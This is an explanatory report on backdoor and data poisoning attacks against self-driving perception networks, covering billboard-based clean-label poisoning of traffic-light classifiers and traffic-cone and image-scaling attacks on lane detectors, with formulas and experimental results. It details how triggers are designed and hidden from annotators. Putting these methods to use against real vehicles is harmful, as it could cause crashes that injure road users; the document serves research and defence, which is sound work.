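# Physical-world backdoor and data poisoning attacks on autonomous driving perception

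## How driving perception is trained and what a backdoor is

Autonomous driving perception is the part of a self-driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, including where the lane, other vehicles and pedestrians are, what a sign means, and what color a traffic light shows. Developers use neural networks for most of this work and train them on recorded, labeled driving data. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters the training data so that a network learns something the attacker wants. The poisoned network has a backdoor if it behaves normally on ordinary roads but gives a wrong answer whenever a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. In a physical-world attack, the trigger is something a vehicle's sensors can detect on the road, such as a traffic cone or the picture on a billboard.

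NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. Its taxonomy of attacks lists real poisoning incidents against a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but none against a vehicle. Evidence on driving comes from researchers' own experiments.

### From sensors to steering

*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the software into sensing, perception and decision layers. The sensing layer collects raw data. Cameras supply images, which capture color and writing. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. Radar measures range and speed and works through rain and fog. Companies combine these sensors very differently. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and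 Passerone, 2026) lists 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for the current system of the robotaxi company Waymo, and eight to eleven exterior cameras with no LiDAR for Tesla. Additional sensors are a safeguard only where they measure the same property. LiDAR can confirm that a truck is standing in the lane, but it cannot register the color of a traffic light, so even a car with many sensors depends on its cameras for that task.

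The perception layer performs several tasks on these data. Lane detection traces the lane markings. Object detection draws a box around each vehicle or pedestrian and labels it, in a flat image or in the three-dimensional point cloud. Classifiers read traffic signs and lights, while semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road, sidewalk or car. The perception layer outputs a list of objects with their positions, speeds and labels. The decision layer uses that list to predict where other road users will go and to plan a trajectory, a sequence of points that the car should pass through at given times. Control software converts the trajectory into commands for throttle, steering and brakes.

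An error near the start of this chain affects every later stage. If a classifier reports a red light as green, the planner does not command the brakes, even though every component after the classifier works correctly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots generally, where a misclassified object leads to unsafe plans and dangerous actions. Errors can also spread between sensors. Gupta and Passerone note that when a system merges raw data or intermediate features, a disturbance in one sensor's stream enters the shared representation before anything has checked it. A system that first makes a separate decision from each sensor can compare those decisions, but it loses some of the benefit of combining the sensors' data.

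Recent systems have fewer separate parts. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move away from individual modules for pedestrians, cars and lights toward a few large models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the resulting design. An encoder fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, and a decoder uses the fused data to predict other road users' behavior and generate the car's trajectory. An end-to-end model computes steering or speed directly from sensor data. Waymo rejects purely end-to-end models as black boxes and has added an onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. This layer could stop some of the consequences of a backdoor, but Waymo says the same decoder also produces signals for the check, so if the perception stage misreads a light,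 the check might well receive the same error.

### The training cycle

A perception network learns from inputs paired with labels, such as a camera image labeled "red". Training software compares the network's output with the label, computes a number called the loss, which grows with the error, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The procedure doesn't specify which part of the image justifies the label. If a red light and some irrelevant object always appear together, either one predicts the label, and the network may come to rely on both. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) base their attack on the difficulty of training a deep network to pick up only causal relations.

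Developers retrain their models continually because vehicles keep encountering situations that the last version handled badly. Waymo uses an automated evaluation system and rider feedback to identify driving that could be better. It then extracts the relevant recordings, runs automatic labelers over them, retrains its models, and tests them in simulation and against its safety framework before release. *AIDE*, a research system for object detection, automates a similar loop with models that relate images to text, because finding and annotating rare objects takes a lot of human effort. Deng and colleagues describe the last step, an over-the-air update that installs the new models in vehicles already on the road.

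Data selection is an obstacle for an attacker who places objects in the physical scene, because a strange object by the roadside has no effect unless a car records it and the recording enters the training set. Labeling is a smaller obstacle, since a labeler who marks the traffic light correctly has no reason to mention the object next to it. If the poisoned model passes its tests, the update delivers it to the whole fleet. The incidents in NIST's taxonomy also depended on continuous updating, because the attackers sent their bad samples after the first release and relied on the systems to learn from them.

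### What a backdoor is, formally

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the training set as $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of inputs and labels, and the network as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. An operator $T(x;\tau)$ adds the trigger $\tau$ to an input $x$. The attacker picks a small set of examples, $I_p$, and replaces each of them with $(T(x_i;\tau),\, y'_i)$, where $y'_i$ is the label that should go with the trigger. With $L$ as the loss, training on the altered set minimizes

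$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \notin I_p} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i \in I_p} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_i;\tau)),\, y'_i\big)\right].$$

The left-hand sum is the loss on the ordinary task, and the right-hand sum is the loss on the trigger rule. Suppose the attacker has relabeled red lights as green wherever the trigger appears. Ignoring the trigger raises the right-hand sum and always answering "green" raises the left-hand sum, so the total is lowest for a network that reads the scene as usual unless the trigger is present. The developer sees only one pool of data and one loss, which falls during training as expected.

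The two parts conflict very little, so the ordinary task hardly suffers. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) argues that in the extreme case of a single poisoned example among many clean ones, the best model for the mixture differs from the best model for clean data only at the poisoned point. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that too large a share of poisoned examples damages performance on clean data, while too small a share leaves the trigger unreliable. A stronger trigger works better, and at a given strength the most effective trigger shifts inputs in the direction where clean data become sparse fastest. On a road, this would seem to favor an arrangement of objects that ordinary recordings rarely contain, although the theorem concerns mathematical shifts of an input rather than physical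 objects.

In *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) add stealth to the attacker's objective, which is to minimize $R_s + \lambda_1 R_b + \lambda_2 R_p$. Here $R_s$ is the error rate on clean examples, $R_b$ is the rate at which the trigger fails to produce the intended output, and $R_p$ is the rate at which a person or a program can spot the poisoned examples. The factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the terms' relative importance. BadNets, which uses a visible patch and a changed label, corresponds to $\lambda_2 = 0$. An attacker with access to the finished network can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data by altering the network's weights directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

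An attacker who changes labels risks detection, because anyone who compares a picture with its label can notice the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples have labels that look correct to a human checker, so $y'_i = y_i$. The attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, such as green lights, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. This is somewhat less effective, because the network can already predict the label from the green light and so learns to rely less on the trigger. NIST reports that clean-label attacks typically require more poisoned examples, but considers their assumptions more realistic. Some clean-label methods, as Li and colleagues describe, first degrade the image's genuine features so that the trigger is easier to learn than they are.

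NIST notes that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. If a city happened to have the same advertisement beside every green light, a network trained on images from that city could learn the same link between the advertisement and a green light that an attacker would plant.

### Measuring an attack

Almost every study reports three numbers, and Abbasi and colleagues give general formulas for them. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, $\rho = |I_p|/N$. Clean accuracy is the probability that the poisoned model predicts the correct label for a test input without the trigger, $\Pr[f_\theta(x) = y]$. The attack success rate is the probability that the model predicts the attacker's target label for an input with the trigger, $\Pr[f_\theta(T(x;\tau)) = y_{\text{tgt}}]$.

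Suppose an attacker alters 200 of the 10,000 training images for a traffic-light classifier, a poisoning rate of 2%. On 1,000 test images without the trigger, the classifier gets 975 right, so its clean accuracy is 97.5%. The same network trained on untouched data gets 980 right. Few developers would investigate a drop of half a percentage point. The tester then adds the trigger to all 1,000 images, of which 600 show red or yellow lights and 400 show green. The target label is "green", and the classifier gives it to 540 of the 600 red and yellow images, so the attack success rate is 90%.

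The formula as written, however, averages over the whole test set. If the classifier also labels the 400 images that really are green as "green", the rate becomes 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. The gap is larger for weak attacks. A trigger that flipped only 60 of the other 600 images would score 10% on those images but 46% on the whole set, where a network with no backdoor would score about 40%. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers count the same inputs. For detection and segmentation, Abbasi and colleagues define success as the fraction of triggered inputs that show the desired misbehavior, such as a missed object or a wrong mask, but each study must also decide what counts as missed or wrong.

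### Other attacks that resemble backdoors

Much data poisoning uses no trigger. In availability poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model performs worse overall. NIST notes that developers can usually detect this because accuracy and other routine measures drop. A backdoor leaves those measures almost unchanged because an ordinary test set does not contain the trigger. NIST also describes targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few inputs chosen in advance, without a trigger.

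Adversarial examples target a model whose training was not tampered with. The attacker looks for a change to the input that makes the model err, often by querying it many times and refining the change after each answer. Gupta and Passerone describe a very simple physical version, in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror onto a 30 km/h speed-limit sign led a classifier to read 80. Li and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to differences between how models and people behave, and backdoors to the excess learning capacity of deep networks, which lets them store an additional rule. The attacker must prepare a backdoor before or during training, but can then use the trigger without querying the model. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

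A backdoor trigger and an adversarial example can look identical on the road. A sticky note on a stop sign is a backdoor trigger if poisoned training has taught the model to associate it with a wrong label, and an adversarial example if it also misleads a model trained on clean data. To tell them apart, testers need to show the same object to a cleanly trained model as a control. Without this control, they cannot establish how much of the effect is due to the poisoning.

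### Scene or file, physical or digital

Papers on these attacks use the word "physical" in more than one sense. Li and colleagues call an attack physical when physical space plays a part in generating the images that contain the trigger, whether or not the attacker edited a file. It is clearer to separate how the poison enters the training data from what the trigger is made of. In scene poisoning, the attacker alters the surroundings that the victim's own vehicles record, without changing any file or label. In file poisoning, the attacker edits or adds recorded data or labels. In both cases, a physical trigger is a real object, marking, light or movement that the sensors detect, while a digital trigger exists only in the data.

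Patel and colleagues combine scene poisoning with a physical trigger, using roadside billboards whose pictures match the state of the traffic light. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) combines file poisoning with a physical trigger. The researchers edited training images on a computer and later placed a real traffic cone on the road. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) combines file poisoning with a digital trigger, a geometric pattern inserted into images for semantic segmentation, and discusses printing the pattern only as a possibility. Scene poisoning with a digital trigger would have little point, because whatever the cars recorded in the street is already a physical cue that the attacker can present again without breaking into a vehicle's computer.

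Most studies use file poisoning, with the researchers putting the poisoned data into the training set themselves. If a real cone then shifts the detected lane in a road test, that is evidence that the trigger still works at a distance, in daylight and through a real camera, but not that an outsider could have poisoned the training set.

### Simulators and tests

Much of the research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that renders towns, traffic and weather and supplies simulated camera and LiDAR data with the correct labels. Researchers can use it to stage situations that would be dangerous or impossible on a real road. Because the whole simulated street is software, researchers studying scene poisoning there have to set a rule that the simulated attacker may change the billboard but not the recorded images or their labels.

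An open-loop test scores a model's outputs on recorded images or scans without using them to control a vehicle. Waymo compares it to a video replay in which the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive a simulated or real vehicle and so change the model's next inputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a structural reason the two can disagree. Open-loop tests evaluate a model in situations that an expert driver got into, while closed-loop tests evaluate it in situations that its own driving created. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) suggests that deviations too small to matter over four seconds of open-loop testing can build up into failures over a route of several minutes.

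A high attack success rate on recorded images is thus weak evidence about whether the car will crash. The car may not react to one misread frame if it reads the surrounding frames correctly, while a slight error in the lane position may grow until the car leaves the road. Closed-loop experiments also need to be repeated, because the same model's driving score on a CARLA benchmark can vary by about five points when only the random seed changes.

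## Billboards that poison a traffic-light classifier

In November 2020 Patel and colleagues published the clearest case of scene poisoning, an attack that uses roadside billboards to poison a traffic-light classifier. The victim is a company that has trained its classifier in one city and is fine-tuning it in another, continuing the training on images its cars record there. The attacker controls electronic billboards near some of the second city's traffic lights but does not tamper with the lights.

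While the cars are gathering data, each billboard shows one picture when its traffic light is red, another when it is yellow and a third when it is green. The labelers mark every image with the true color, which makes this a clean-label attack, but the network can learn to identify the color from either the lamp or the picture. After the company deploys the retrained network, the attacker rearranges the pictures, so that the green light's picture might appear with red.

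The trigger here is a mismatch between the billboard and the lamp, both of which the network has seen many times, rather than an object such as a sticker or a traffic cone. As long as the images keep the original pairing of billboards and lamp colors, both cues indicate the same color, so a network that relies on the billboard can score as well as one that relies on the lamp. Testing on held-out images from the second city would not reveal the attack, because those images contain the same correlation.

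### The experiment and its results

Patel and colleagues ran the attack in CARLA. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, to classify traffic lights in town A, which has 24 lights. They then retrained it in town B, which has 37, with about 12,400 images for each color. Before retraining, the network classified 65.51% of images correctly in town B, and retraining on clean images raised this to 98.25%. They then repeated the retraining with billboards at some or all of the lights. The last five rows of the table give the accuracy after the attacker has permuted the pictures.

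| Lights with a billboard during retraining | Share of town B's lights | Accuracy in town B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 0% | 65.51% |
| None (after clean retraining) | 0% | 98.25% |
| 3 | 8% | 77% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% |

Poisoning three lights cancelled about two-thirds of the improvement from retraining, and poisoning nine made the retrained network slightly worse than the old one. If every light supplied an equal share of the test images, the three lights would account for only 8% of them, too few to cause the 21-point drop alone. The network most likely applied what it had learned at those three lights to billboards beside other lights, though a test weighted toward the poisoned lights would have the same effect.

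The 33.89% result for 37 lights probably means that the network still uses the lamps for some of its answers and isn't guessing, although naming colors at random would score a similar 33.3%. A network that relied entirely on the billboards would be wrong every time after the switch and score 0%. If every answer came either from the lamp, at the 98.25% accuracy of clean retraining, or from the permuted picture, the lamp would account for about 35% of the answers and the picture for about 65%. Overall accuracy can't rule out other explanations, such as a network that answers "red" whenever the two cues conflict, but a breakdown by color could.

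Accuracy hardly changes when the number of lights with billboards rises from nine to 18, but it falls by 28 points at 37. This is probably because the network has to read the lamps to classify lights without billboards correctly, so retraining keeps improving that skill as long as some lights have none. When every light has a billboard, the network can classify all the training images without reading the lamps.

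### Why a few lights are enough

Three lights are a small part of town B, and most of the training images from such a run contain no poisoned billboard. But how reliably the picture predicts the color in the images where it appears matters much more to the network's training than its share of all images.

Suppose that the roughly 37,200 images are spread evenly over the 37 lights. Each light then supplies about 1,000 images, so three poisoned lights supply about 3,000, or 1,000 for each color. (Few lights therefore do not mean few poisoned frames.) Let $G$ be the picture that goes with green. Then

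$$P(\text{green}\mid G)=\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000}=1, \qquad P(\text{green})=\frac{12{,}400}{37{,}200}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

If the company doubled the number of images from clean lights, $P(\text{green}\mid G)$ would still be 1, because none of the added images contains $G$. An ordinary advertisement that has no connection with the lights doesn't help the network predict their color, even if it is visible in 30,000 images, thirty times as many as contain $G$. About 10,000 of those images show green, so the probability of green given the advertisement is 1/3, the same as without it.

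The training procedure treats the two cases accordingly. Let $w$ be the weight with which the network counts $G$ as evidence for green. Let $b_i$ be 1 if image $i$ contains $G$ and 0 if it does not, $p_i$ the probability that the network gives to green, and $y_i$ 1 if the label is green and 0 otherwise. With the usual loss for classifiers, the slope that determines how training changes $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,(p_i-y_i).$$

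Images without the picture have $b_i=0$ and drop out of the sum. Images with the picture are all labeled green, so each contributes a negative term, $p_i-1$, and every training step raises $w$. Clean images slow the increase, because the sum is divided by the total number of images $N$, but they do not reverse it. In a real network many features share the same weights, so clean images have some indirect influence.

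The formula also suggests why an unfamiliar city is a good place for such an attack. Once the network classifies a lamp correctly and confidently, $p_i$ is near 1 and the image adds almost nothing to $w$. When retraining began in town B, the network was wrong about a third of the time, so the billboard could reduce the loss on many images.

Suppose a network that has learned both cues combines them as independent evidence, and after retraining $G$ favors green over red by 99 to 1. The attacker shows $G$ beside a red light. From far away, the lamp is a few blurred pixels and favors red by only 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, in favor of green. Close up, the lamp might favor red by 999 to 1, and the combined odds would then favor red by about 10 to 1. Partial reliance of this kind would produce accuracies between 0% and 98%, as in the experiment.

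### Shortcut learning

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a cue that predicts the label in training but has no lasting connection with it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that determine whether a network will use such a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. In experiments on artificial datasets with controlled levels of both, networks could rely on a sufficiently available cue over a more predictive one. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of the usual nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased.

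One of their experiments resembles the billboard case and uses the same architecture, a ResNet18. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape helped predict the label. When both colors were equally predictive, the network relied more on the larger shape, and this effect grew with the difference in size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied mainly on the circle even if its color was less predictive. A billboard usually covers far more of a camera image than the lamp beside it. In the attack, it also predicts the label perfectly wherever it appears, so it is no less predictive than the lamp. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also finds that networks learn a shortcut more readily when it correlates more strongly with the true label.

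Hermann and colleagues' two shapes appeared in every image, so that experiment doesn't show what happens when a shortcut is rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, took three standard sets of small images, each with 50,000 or more training examples, and added a fixed pattern to a handful of examples from one class without changing any labels. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a threshold (ten percentage points for a dataset with ten classes). With the strongest pattern, a layer of random noise, one to three altered examples produced a significant increase. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, and on one dataset it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the models they trained.

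They then tried natural settings, such as autumn scenery, grass or dim light, as cues in photographs of objects. For each trial they removed all photographs with one setting from the training data, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the data, made the network significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for the chosen kind.

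This is good evidence that a rare cue can affect a network, but a higher probability for the wrong class is a weaker effect than a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy on images with the pattern fall further only at around 10 to 100 altered examples. Networks learned the pattern even when the training software shifted images at random, so a cue can work even if it moves within the frame, as a billboard would when seen from a moving car. Their mathematical model also predicts that reliance on the pattern jumps with the first few examples and then grows more slowly. Patel and colleagues' figures have a similar shape at first, with 21 points lost to the first three lights and another 15 to the next 15. However, three lights are already a much larger share of the data than the share at which the model predicts a jump.

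### Causal confusion in imitation learning

The same problem has a longer history in imitation learning, where a network learns to drive by copying recorded human actions. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the input is a camera image and the label is what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It reproduces the recordings very well, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after braking starts. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information.

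*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the example into the notation of causal inference, in which $do(X)$ means that someone sets $X$ deliberately rather than observing it. In the recordings, $P(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. But switching the light on by hand does not make a driver brake, so $P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))$ equals $P(\text{brake})$, which is small. Similarly, in town B's training data $P(\text{green}\mid G)=1$, but $P(\text{green}\mid do(G))=1/3$ because putting up a picture has no effect on a traffic light. When the attacker permutes the pictures, the network still uses $P(\text{green}\mid G)$ when it should use $P(\text{green}\mid do(G))$.

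Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, turn this into a definition of robustness. They divide everything that shapes an image into causal factors $S$, such as the traffic light, and confounding factors $T$, such as the dashboard light or nearby buildings. A driving policy $\pi$, the rule that turns an observation $o$ into an action, is robust if

$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(S=s,\,T=t)) = P(\pi(o)\mid do(S=s,\,T=t'))$$

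for all values $s$, $t$ and $t'$. Applied to a classifier, this means that changing the billboard while the lamp stays the same must not change the answer. Patel and colleagues' permutation is a direct test of that condition, and their network failed it.

De Haan and colleagues tested their idea on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In image tasks, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's recorded moves better than networks without the symbol but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier driving experiment in a near-photorealistic video game. A network given the car's past positions matched held-out recordings more closely than one without them, but it had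 about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and needed more interventions. A low error on held-out data therefore does not show that a network uses the right cue, and for the same reason, testing on town B's own images could not expose the billboards.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the 2019 demonstrations used simplified environments with a deliberately added irrelevant cue. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) provide a more realistic test in CARLA, using 200 human demonstrations that Banayeeanzade and colleagues had recorded on ten routes. In the confounded version, the researchers drew icons along the top of every frame. A red circle imitates a brake light, and arrows show the previous steering direction, with their thickness indicating the previous throttle. The traffic and the expert's actions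 are unchanged.

The measure is CARLA's driving score, which combines success, safety and efficiency. For plain behavioral cloning, the score fell from 47.83% to 32.77% on the routes used in training and from 12.20% to 8.83% on new routes. Each figure is an average of 20 drives. The drop on new routes is small enough to come from the random seed alone, but the drop on training routes is too large to dismiss easily. These are closed-loop results, so they show an irrelevant cue affecting how a simulated car drives, which the billboard experiment did not measure.

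AutoFocus-IL is a training method designed to keep the network's attention on relevant objects. A model that relates images to text identifies the objects that matter for the expert's action, and the training loss then penalizes activity in the driving network that responds to other parts of the image. On the familiar routes, this raised the score to 62.36% with ordinary images and 44.73% with the icons. The improved network was still sensitive to the false cue, since the icons lowered its score by almost 18 points, compared with 15 for plain cloning.

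Gong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real robot arm and physical distracting objects in the background. When trained with plain cloning, the arm lifted a carrot in five of ten attempts without the objects and in one of ten with them. With their method, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts in both cases. Ten attempts are few, but the results suggest that physical clutter seen through a real camera can have the same effect as the icons did in simulation.

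None of these studies involves an attacker. The icons still show the previous action during the test, but the network now chooses that action itself, so seeing a mistake in the icons can lead it to repeat the mistake, and the driving gets worse. In Patel and colleagues' attack, someone chooses the cue, keeps it reliable while the cars are recording, and later breaks the link at a chosen time. The two cases are statistically similar, yet *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) finds that research on backdoor poisoning and research on spurious correlations have remained largely separate, and suggests that methods from either field could help the other.

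### Limits of the billboard experiment

The attacker needs billboards that appear in the same camera image as the traffic light and change in step with it for as long as the cars are collecting data, which requires knowing the state of each light. Small delays would weaken the attack only to a limited extent. If a light is green for 30 seconds and yellow for three, a billboard that lags by one second still shows the green picture for 97% of the green phase, though it shows the yellow picture for only two-thirds of the yellow phase. The layout of an intersection could be a greater problem. Drivers on the cross street face red when the main road has green, so a billboard visible from both directions would link the same picture to both red and green. The attacker would need screens that only one stream of traffic can see.

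Patel and colleagues tested one small classifier, a ResNet18, whose input had to include enough of the scene to show a billboard. A system that first locates the lamp and then classifies a tight crop around it would exclude most billboards before determining the color. Larger models that combine images from several cameras over time take in more context, which could help them disregard an irrelevant billboard or give them more opportunities to use it. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

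The reported numbers are also single-frame accuracies, which weight both kinds of error equally, although reading a green light as red makes a car stop unnecessarily and reading a red light as green may send it into crossing traffic. With three poisoned lights, the error rate is 23%. If errors were independent, a majority vote over nine successive frames would reduce it to about 3.5%. But the billboard is there in all nine frames and misleads the network in the same direction each time, so voting would probably help much less. Measuring how often the car would run the light would require a closed-loop test.

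The billboard attack has no known replication and no known trial on a real road, where glare, distance and the flicker of electronic screens would change the images from one recording to the next. Like NIST's taxonomy, *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) lists no real poisoning incident involving a vehicle. The closest successor, *Mirage* (2026), also restricts its attacker to changing the scene and leaves the labels correct, but it targets object detection in LiDAR scans. It lists traffic-light classification among the camera tasks for which researchers had already demonstrated physical, clean-label backdoors. The traffic-light demonstration still consists of simulated images from two CARLA towns.

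## Traffic cones and mud that shift the detected lane

A lane detector traces each lane line as a series of points, whereas a traffic-light classifier picks one of three colors. An attacker can therefore train a lane detector to misplace a line by any distance in either direction, and researchers have to decide how far off a detected lane must be before an attack counts as a success. The three main studies of backdoors in lane detectors date from 2022, 2024 and 2025, and the two later teams each tried to correct weaknesses in the earlier triggers. All three studies used file poisoning with physical triggers: real cones, mud or printed pictures of mud.

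An attacker who poisons a dataset may not know what kind of lane detector the developer will train on it. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) distinguishes four kinds. Segmentation networks such as SCNN classify each pixel by whether it lies on a lane line. Row-wise networks such as UltraFast predict the line's most likely position in each image row. Curve-fitting networks such as PolyLaneNet output the coefficients of a polynomial. Anchor-based networks such as LaneATT start from straight candidate lines and compute sideways corrections. A poisoned image can affect all four because they learn from the same labeled points.

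### Two cones and a redrawn lane

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on lane detection. The attacker is a company that sells driving data to the developer or annotates it, and can slip a few altered images into the training set. The trigger is two traffic cones placed close together in the adjacent lane, near the boundary, one upright and the other on its side. Cones are common enough on roads to attract no attention, but Han and colleagues found no example of this arrangement in the usual traffic datasets. Both the shape and the position have to match, so accidental activation is unlikely.

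In the simpler of the two attacks, the attacker pastes the cones into a training image, scaled to suit the camera, and redraws one lane boundary so that it bends the wrong way. The other boundaries keep their correct labels. A network trained on such images learns that the boundary bends when the cones are present, so the attacker can later trigger the error by placing two real cones beside a road. An annotation company that returns only labels could not carry out this attack, because the cones must also be added to the images. A data vendor that supplies both images and labels is a more plausible attacker.

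The second attack hides the mismatch between the redrawn boundary and the paint on the road by exploiting a routine step in training. Camera images are usually larger than a network's input, so the training software shrinks them first. Han and colleagues take an image $s_0$ of a road that curves right, together with its correct label, and an image $s_1$ of a road that curves left. They add the cones to the left-hand bend, which gives $s_1^t$, and search for a new image $s_0^*$ that solves

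$$\arg\min_{s_0^*}\Big(\lVert s_0^*-s_0\rVert_2+\lVert \text{scale}(s_0^*)-s_1^t\rVert_2\Big).$$

The first term measures how much the new image differs from the right-hand bend at full size. The second measures how much the shrunken version differs from the left-hand bend with cones. If both are small, a person who opens the file sees a right-hand bend with a matching label, while the network trains on a left-hand bend with cones, labelled as right-hand. The network learns to predict a right-hand bend when cones stand beside a left-hand one.

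Both terms can be small because shrinking an image discards information. Going from 1280 × 720 pixels to PolyLaneNet's 320 × 180 turns each block of 16 pixels into one. Suppose the scaling function computes that pixel from the four in the middle of the block. To make the resulting pixel 60 brightness levels darker, the attacker darkens those four by 60 and leaves the other 12 alone, so the original block becomes only 15 levels darker on average. LaneATT's input is 640 × 360, where each pixel replaces only four, which leaves much less room to hide a second picture.

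The attacker needs to know which scaling function the developer uses. Han and colleagues examined 21 open-source lane detectors and found that nearly all used one of two common functions, bilinear or bicubic. They suggest preparing poisoned images for each candidate function, since those made for the wrong one would do no harm. But the four networks they attacked have four different input sizes, and an image made for one size will not reliably scale to the intended picture at another. An attacker who knew nothing about the network would therefore need versions for different input sizes as well as different functions.

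The attack is clean-label only to someone who checks the full-size images, because the scaled-down versions show the cones and a plainly wrong label. Han and colleagues expect annotators to inspect the full-size images, since scaling normally happens inside the training software.

### Deviations in degrees

Han and colleagues measure success with a rotation angle. Let $P_s$ be the car's position, $P_g$ the midpoint between the far ends of the lane's two true boundaries, and $P_t$ the same midpoint for the detected boundaries. The angle is

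$$\alpha=\arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert_2\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert_2}.$$

An accurate detector has an angle near zero. The researchers poisoned between 20 and 100 (0.6% to 2.8%) of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a standard set of highway images, and trained the four networks on the result. They tested each network on 50 clean images and on the same 50 with cones added. The table gives the average angle on the images with cones for the attack with redrawn labels.

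| Detector | Clean network | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images | Average over all poisoned networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 24.0° |

With the same cones, the clean networks stayed within about three degrees, so the poisoning caused the deviation. Twenty poisoned images produced most of the effect, and using a hundred added only one to five degrees. On images without cones, the poisoned networks were as accurate as the clean ones, with average angles of 0.5 to 2.8 degrees.

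For the hidden version of the attack, the researchers altered images of 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends. This version produced averages of 21.3 to 34.9 degrees, while the clean networks again stayed below five degrees.

These angles are large, but they are not steering angles. Han and colleagues appear to compute them from points in the camera image, where perspective distorts directions on the ground. The angles are also arccosines, which are never negative, so their average measures how far the detected lane moved but not whether it moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

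The paper's introduction also gives a success rate of about 96%, without explaining how the researchers calculated it. In an appendix, they calculate a more conventional rate, the share of images on which accuracy falls by more than a chosen threshold, and find it very low for every network. They attribute this to the formula, which includes every lane boundary in view although the attack affects only the lane the car is in. When they inspected the images, they found that the attack had succeeded in most cases.

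Han and colleagues also tested the attack with real cones on two vehicles, a development car running Baidu's Apollo driving software and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a parking area and on an ordinary road. In one run the small vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This closed-loop result shows that real cones can activate a backdoor that a network learned from cones pasted into images. The paper documents the trials with pictures and videos but does not report how many runs there were or how many succeeded, so the attack's reliability can't be judged from it.

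### Mud without a fixed shape

Two cones appear to grow, shift and change angle as a car approaches them, and the light may differ from that in the training images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* that a trigger with a fixed appearance is poorly suited to these conditions. Their attack, BadLANE, uses mud-colored patches with no fixed shape.

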